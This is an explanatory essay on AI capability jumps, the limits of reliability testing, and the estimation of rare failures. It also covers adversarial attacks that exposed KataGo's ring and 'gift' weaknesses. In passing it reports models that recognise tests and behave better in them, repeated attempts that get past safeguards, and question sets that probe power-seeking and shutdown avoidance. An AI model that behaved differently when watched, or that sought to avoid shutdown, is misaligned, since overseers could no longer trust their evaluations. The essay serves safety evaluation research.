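Steady average progress can also look abrupt on a single task. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range around the model's time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks and never solved another third. As horizons grow, many tasks go from never being solved to always being solved, so a person who cares about only one of them sees a sudden change.

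Progress also differs between kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful.

The time-horizon trend is more robust than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time depends on the period measured. In January 2026, METR estimated it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

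Part of that speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.6 minutes in METR's revised estimates, so its successors passed through the easier range just as the trend seemed to accelerate.

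In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no scale of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, so nobody can say how big a leap was. One partial answer is to measure a jump by how much longer the old trend would have taken to reach the same score.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen tests of hacking ability into one index. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models equal, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

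The index mostly measures how well models exploit known weaknesses. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262 percent above its 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

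Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos was on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. Mythos Preview came earlier than a trend based on time alone would have predicted. People inside Anthropic who knew its size had less reason to be surprised than everyone else.

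AISI was surprised again when new models solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike earlier networks, it had no planted weak route, and its security was stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

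The jump from no successes to all successes probably overstates the underlying improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on shorter tasks. Success rose from 94 to 100 percent on simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, while the ability to evade detection barely changed. Over a long attack, gains of that size can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success, as in the table of 20 steps. If each step succeeds 85 percent of the time, all 20 will succeed only about 4 percent of the time.

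Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result because Zero Energy had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. When the two tests ran, no one could yet know how the models would perform against a well-defended real company.

A trend's slope can also change, which matters more in the long run. A model family that jumps seven months ahead and then resumes its old pace stays seven months ahead, whereas one that starts progressing twice as fast is a year ahead after one year and two years ahead after two. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between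 March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A forum comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the same published points with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Outsiders cannot determine which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The clearest sign of a changed slope comes from pretraining loss. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss is a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot have caused this change. However, the sample comes from one company's code, and Cotra and Denain chose the turning point to fit the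 data. If abilities do appear at certain levels of loss, as Du and colleagues found, models will now reach those levels much sooner than they would have on the old trend.

### Forecasts that were too late and too early

Hendrycks and colleagues use historical forecasts to argue that sudden developments make accidents hard to avoid. They write that experts often underestimate how long a breakthrough will take, but they evidently mean "overestimate", since their examples are of experts who expected a breakthrough too late or not at all.

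The examples are also less clear-cut than they look. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, but the prediction was a private remark after a discouraging season. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. However, Szilard did not know which element would work, and the first reactor did not run until nine years later.

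In 1939, Enrico Fermi reportedly put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at ten percent. His estimate may not have been an error, because a good forecaster who gives many events a ten percent chance should see one in ten of them happen. The story is worth telling because the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 is the best of the four examples. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player.

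It is also easy to list cases where experts expected progress too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for one to beat the champion in a match. Examples chosen because experts were wrong cannot show how often experts are wrong, or whether they more often expect progress too early or too late.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours (with a range of 5.3 to 66), Cotra (2026), in *I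 underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from the old ones, but it is a reason not to revise a forecast too far after one striking result.

### How long a safety assessment stays valid

Safety assessments of AI models usually rest on two claims: that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, and that it would not try. A capability jump can undermine the first claim, and emergent misalignment can undermine the second, even though the assessment may have been accurate for the old model. When the refund shop's new drafting model can issue refunds by itself, the shop's earlier tests offer no protection because they never had to cover that ability.

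OpenAI had to abandon an assessment of the first kind in 2026. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking ability, one level below "Critical". A model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule this out for Astra, a later model. It then had to reconsider precautions designed for a High model, though nothing was wrong with the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

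Even without a jump, assessments go out of date quickly. At METR's rate, horizons more than triple in six months, so we learn little about a December model that can do 25-hour tasks from assessing a June model that can do eight-hour ones. A company that tests every six months and wants to allow for another model seven months ahead of trend should ask what it would do about a model 13 months ahead of the last one it tested, with a horizon about twelve times as long.

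Such a calculation assumes that test results carry over to real work, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives reason to doubt. At 80 percent reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than tests, but the gap is less reassuring about hacking than about office work, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has succeeded and try again if it hasn't.

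Forecasters can still project average progress over the next few months with some confidence, as long as they watch for a change in slope. They can count completed steps as well as completed tasks, to see a long task coming within reach before any model finishes it. If they already have an ability in mind, they can give small models extra training and look for early signs of it. These methods don't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, and they work even less well for failures that occur once in a million uses. They also would not have predicted emergent misalignment, because before 2025 few people would have thought to ask a model trained on insecure code about its views on humanity.

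## Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose the refund shop tests a new drafting model on 10,000 old complaints and the model gets every refund right. The shop has good evidence that mistakes are uncommon. But a failure that happens once in a million uses has only a 1 percent chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, and a popular model could fail that way many times a day.

### What a clean test shows

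If the model fails on each use with probability p, it will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn). The shop wants to know the highest p that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, it stops at the p for which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

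When a model passes every test, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. For a model with 100 million uses a day, a perfect score is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300 million clean tests, as many uses as the model gets in three days.

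Testing can achieve much more when people use a system rarely. The agent that closes the shop's accounts runs 12 times a year. After 3,000 clean trial runs on realistic simulated accounts, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000 closings, or about one failure every 83 years.

The 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test series in 20 would find no failures. The chance that the rate is below the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how reliable such models usually are.

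The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. Developers often have another AI model grade large tests. If the grader catches only a share s of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(sn), so a grader that misses half of them doubles the limit. If the grader has the same blind spot as the model, s is zero for that kind of failure, and a clean result sets no limit.

### A billion hours without a failure

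Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested a language model. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. A single copy of a system that just met the target would run for an average of about 114,000 years before its first catastrophic failure.

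*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. One copy of software that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

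Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a period without failures. If the person starts with no opinion about the program and then sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will survive the next 10,000 is about 9 percent. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe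 a billion such hours, or start with other strong reasons to trust the program.

A developer's good record is weak evidence that the next program will be reliable enough. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next program a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next program will fall short.

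Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that this helps, but warned that the results then depend on whether the simulator is realistic and whether the software that judges them is correct. They also denied having set one numerical limit for every system, since engineers can make very different claims about the dependability of a nuclear shutdown program of a few lines and an air traffic control network.

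### Faults that almost never appear

Some faults in ordinary software cause failures so rarely that almost no test could find them. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) describes data that Adams, an IBM researcher, collected over years and published in 1984. In IBM's major products, the most active faults caused a failure about every 18 months, and the rarest did so less than once in 5,000 years. More than half caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Engineers could remove over 60 percent of the faults and still reduce failures by less than 3 percent.

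These figures are for one running copy. If a million copies are in use, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on each copy will appear on one of them about every two days. Adams's data are old, and Derek Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that the data set is tiny. But it is one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

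Common faults show up first, so each further hour of testing tends to achieve less than the one before. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units.

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way to limit the remaining failure rate without knowing how rare each fault is. Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate r, and engineers remove it the first time it appears. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−rt). Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is therefore

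r × e^(−rt)

If r is large, testing will almost certainly have exposed the fault. If r is tiny, the fault has probably survived but will rarely cause trouble. The worst case lies between these extremes. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rt)e^(−rt), which is zero when r = 1/t. At that point the contribution is 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. For 10,000 hours of testing, the numbers are:

| Average time between failures from one fault | Chance that the fault survives testing | Expected later failures per million hours |
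|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |

If a program starts with N faults, its expected failure rate after t hours of testing is at most N/(et), where e is about 2.718. With 50 faults and 10,000 hours of testing, that limit is 50/27,183, or one failure every 544 hours. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion hours would take 2.1 million years of testing.

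The limit is an average over many possible test histories, so an unlucky program can do worse. It is also a worst case, since it assumes every fault has the most troublesome rate. Bishop and Bloomfield expected it to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. Their comparison with field data broadly supports this, although telephone switches sometimes did more than ten times better than the limit. They later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution.

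The formula is hard to apply to a neural network because nobody knows N, the number of faults. Engineers can estimate it for ordinary software from the program's length, but a language model might fail in a slightly different way on each of countless questions. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, where testing and repair don't change the failure rate. Language models are probably closer to this extreme than ordinary programs.

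### Where the assumptions fail for AI

These calculations hold only if the tests resemble real use, the trials are independent and the system stays the same. The limit on remaining faults also depends on repairs being successful. AI systems can violate all of these assumptions.

Real use can include inputs that the tests lacked. Between 1 March and 1 September, the refund shop handled about 1.84 million refunds without misreading a comma. By the rule of three, the upper limit is 1.6 such errors per million refunds. That limit was correct for American orders but useless for German ones. Microsoft's load tests, which concentrated on weaker machines, had the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

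Testing a system under the conditions before and after a change can reveal failures, but only if someone has thought of the change. Before 2000, for example, engineers could test software with dates on both sides of the new year, as Peter Ladkin suggests in the mailing-list discussion to which Jones contributed. But people can ask a language model anything, so its developers can't predict every way next year's questions will differ from this year's.

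Test results are not independent when the tests are too similar. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 test questions from 100 templates, and the model either handles every version of a template correctly or fails on all of them. The test then amounts to only 100 trials. If the model passes them all, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

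Repairs can add faults as well as remove them. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair could do unlimited damage, and that running the software for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. AI developers often repair a model by training it further, and the experiments with insecure code showed that further training can change a model's behaviour in areas far removed from the original fault. Strictly speaking, the count of tests without a failure therefore restarts at zero with each new version.

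Diagnosis can also be slow. If engineers need to see d failures before they can find and remove a fault, Bishop and Bloomfield's limit becomes Nd/(et). In the example with 50 faults, needing 20 failures for each repair would raise the limit from one failure every 544 hours to one every 27 hours.

A model's average failure rate is less relevant when attackers choose the inputs. Even an attacker who only repeats the same request can make a rare failure likely. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the model's safeguards, an attacker who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

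The hardest case is a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose it recognises 99 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 100 provide any evidence about real use, so the limit on the failure rate is again 3 percent. If the model recognises every test, clean results set no limit, however many tests of the same kind are run. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested, so their lower attack rate may not carry over to real use.

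### Forecasting rare behaviour

Engineers can measure how much a bridge bends to detect weakness before it collapses. Ordinary software gives few such warning signs, because a small change in the input can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Language models do give a useful sign because they choose their words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once.

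Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a question produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. When the behaviour is writing a particular sentence, researchers can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives each successive word, even if the model never writes it. They can rank the test questions by how likely each is to cause a failure.

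The forecast uses only the questions with the highest probabilities. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, two thirds of its previous size. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in questions, to about 2.7, then 1.8, then 1.2. The riskiest question in a million would then produce the behaviour about 6.5 percent of the time, although no question in the test did so more than once in 10,000 tries.

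Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher, then draw a straight line through the points and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on Claude models, using machine-written requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test questions to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method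 that fitted a curve to all the scores.

The method also worked for some behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for different jobs, such as sales or medical advice, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

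The forecasts in these experiments covered at most about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, whereas a popular service may receive billions a day. The later questions also came from the same source as the test questions, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore accounts for the larger number of questions in real use, but not for how those questions differ from the ones tested.

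If one prompt in a hundred million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts will contain about 100. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts may not predict what happens on the rare ones. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

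One proposed method changes the model instead of the forecast. Training repeatedly forecasts the risk in a large set of inputs from a small part of it, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. It blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement for a small Qwen model was a factor of 3.3. This training can probably correct only for kinds of input that the large set contains, so unfamiliar inputs remain a problem.

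Another way to study a rare failure is to make it happen more often, then adjust for that when estimating its normal rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed why testing one answer per request is not enough. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around their safeguards. When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. In 10,000 tries at each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them and Qwen to 64 percent.

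Finding rare failures by repeated sampling takes many tries, so Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

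Small changes to a request could alter the risk by several powers of ten, even when nobody was trying to defeat the safeguards, so an accurate risk estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another. Angell and colleagues found that they could still predict the average and worst risk on new requests by measuring the risk of many requests and applying extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues had done.

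Importance sampling requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes another that doesn't alter the model. Ordinary sampling may need about a million answers to measure a rate of one in 100,000, so this second method concentrates on partly written answers that look likely to lead to the rare behaviour.

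All these methods can measure an unwanted behaviour only after someone has defined it. They could have estimated how often a model writes insults, but nobody would have used them to look for the comma error in the refund shop unless they already suspected it. Deliberately producing severe failures may also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum warn, especially when the model can act in the real world.

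### What can add to the evidence from tests

Testing is good at exposing common failures. A model that fails on average once in 100 uses has only a 5 percent chance of passing 300 independent tests. A single observed failure also proves that a flaw exists, even if the tests don't resemble real use. When no test fails, the results support an upper limit on the failure rate under the tested conditions. That limit may be enough for a system that people rarely use or whose failures do little harm. For systems that must meet a stricter limit, developers need other kinds of evidence.

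Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. At IBM, Mills and colleagues had programmers use mathematical reasoning to check code against its specification before running it. In an early project, the checked code provided about half of the product's functions but caused less than 10 percent of the severe failures. These figures come from the people who promoted the method, and more careful design may explain some of the benefit.

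A proof applies to a formal description of a system, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that the description may not match the real world. This is a serious obstacle for language models because nobody can write a complete formal definition of a fair refund or a harmless answer. It is easier to prove something about the ordinary software around the model. The shop could prove that its payment program never refunds more than the customer paid. The proof would cover German orders before the shop had received any, as long as the order records were right, and it would still hold after the shop replaced the drafting model.

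Such a design limit makes one kind of error less harmful, but it does not make the model more reliable, and the model could still refuse refunds that the shop owes. Its advantage is that the shop has to trust only a few lines of code, which people can hope to get completely right. If the shop has good grounds to be 99 percent sure that the payment check contains no faults, then there is at least a 99 percent chance that no fault in the check will cause a failure, however many refunds it handles. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to use this kind of argument more. It can hardly apply to a large neural network, which makes errors even when it is working normally.

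Butler and Finelli argue that adding a second safeguard does not overcome the limits of testing, because engineers cannot establish by testing that the two safeguards fail independently. To confirm that both almost never fail together, engineers would have to run about as many tests as they would need for a single safeguard with the same target failure rate.

Knowledge of a model's internals could help most with inputs that no test contains. If researchers understood how the drafting model reads prices, they might discover before the first German order arrived that it ignores decimal commas. Today's methods are much more limited. Angell and colleagues can push a model towards harmful answers but cannot explain everything that leads to one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that other researchers have used a network's structure to estimate rare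 outputs more accurately than ordinary sampling can. Those networks had random, untrained weights, and trained language models are much harder to analyse this way.

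## How long flaws have stayed hidden

The refund shop's comma flaw went unnoticed for six months because no American order contained a decimal comma. Some flaws, like this one, stay hidden because their trigger is rare. Others stay hidden because they cause harm slowly, or because nobody has looked in the right way, even though the flaw would be easy to see.

People who breathe in asbestos fibres may develop mesothelioma, a cancer, but usually only decades later. A perfect medical examination of every exposed worker after one year would have found almost no sign of it. AI chatbots have been in mass use only since late 2022, so nobody could yet have recorded a harm from that use that takes 20 years to appear.

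The cause of a delay determines what could shorten it. More tests or more users will eventually produce a rare trigger, but they may not reveal a flaw in a blind spot if every tester and user approaches the system in the same way.

### How KataGo lost to a weak player

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible future positions. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions before each move.

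In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but could not see the network's internal values. Because the attacker would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it won.

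The first attacker won by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's computation, it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

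They trained the attacker again, against the patched program, and it found a much worse flaw. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information about empty points around the ring, counts the same points several times, and so judges the group to be very safe.

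More search helped KataGo, but not enough. These are the attacker's results against the original, unpatched program:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

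The attacker was bad at Go, and a novice on the research team beat it comfortably, according to the project's page *Human games*. Its wins therefore came from one specific weakness in KataGo.

People could use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then played the strongest KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and won another after giving the bot nine free stones, an enormous advantage. Pelrine also won six of nine games against another program, Leela Zero. Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, but other people soon repeated the attack against several programs from different developers.

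KataGo's users, including professionals, had about three years to find this flaw, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. The rings that trigger it are rare in normal play. The larger obstacle was probably that human opponents were trying to play well, so they had no reason to spend a whole game steering towards a strange shape. KataGo's training against itself also rewarded playing well, and gave it no reason to do this either. The researchers did not know about the weakness until their attacker had learned to use it.

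Before the project began, one of the researchers had built by hand an unusual position in which Black can always win with a simple strategy. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40 percent of the time. That position inspired the project, although it involved a different weakness from the one the researchers later found.

### Repairs that did not last

In December 2022 Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games against the repaired KataGo searching 4,096 positions. It still captured rings, but in a different part of the board. Its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo had dropped from 97 to 56 percent, so it had adapted to the repair rather than simply becoming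 stronger.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs. The first was Wu's continuing training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. For the third, they built a new program around a transformer, the type of network that language models use, in case the older design was causing the problem. Each program searched 65,536 positions per move.

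| Repair | Wins by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All of these attackers captured rings, but the repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one attacker trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the defender won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The attacker in the table was trained with 26 percent as much computation as the defender.

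Another attacker found a flaw unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones as if it could recapture, even though the rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions.

In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, KataGo's developer explained why the repairs generalised so badly. Rings come in a huge number of varieties, depending on their size, what lies inside them and which groups are racing to capture which. Self-play produces too few of them for the network to learn them well. An attacker finds one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and has no reason to look for the others. The gift attack has a similar origin. The rule about repetition almost never matters, and the network had apparently learned to ignore it.

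*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same behavior in a different kind of AI system, a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training against one weakness cut successful attacks on it by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new attacker then found another weak point.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that combines the old design with transformer layers. This network lowered the estimated chance of a successful ring attack from 70 to 24 percent, but the test used 24 games from the original attack, and the other repairs also did well against old attacks. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues gives little reason to expect that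 the switch alone removed the flaw, though only a test against a newly trained attacker could settle this.

A flaw's date of discovery is therefore less definite than it seems. Researchers found the ring weakness in 2022, but in 2024 they were still finding new versions of it in programs whose developer knew about it and was trying to remove it.

### A record of AI flaws

Few AI flaws have both a documented beginning and a documented end. Some of the best evidence comes from developers' own accounts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs in the software that runs its Claude models. One bug, introduced on 5 August 2025, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour.

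Another bug, in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), could make Claude drop the most likely next word. Anthropic's engineers had noticed a symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the compiler bug. The three bugs overlapped and affected different servers at different times, which made users' complaints look contradictory. Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

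Flaws can also come from ordinary mistakes in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the report on the model's testing published with its release, says that early versions were too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses deploying them, partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this.

Tests of AI contain flaws too. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, appeared in September 2020 and became a standard measure of language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample by hand and estimated that 6.5 percent of the questions contained an error. Of the virology questions they checked, 57 percent did. Once the best models scored around 90 percent, faulty questions could account for many of the answers still marked wrong.

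The table puts these cases beside others from earlier in this account.

| Flaw | Entered | Recognised | How it came to light | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions in MMLU | September 2020 | Measured in June 2024 | Researchers rechecked questions by hand | Distorted scores |
| KataGo's weakness with rings | Probably by 2019 | By December 2022 | Researchers trained an attacker | Lost 97% of games to a weak player |
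| Compiler bug affecting Claude | By December 2024 | September 2025 | Engineers removed a workaround | Sometimes dropped the likeliest word |
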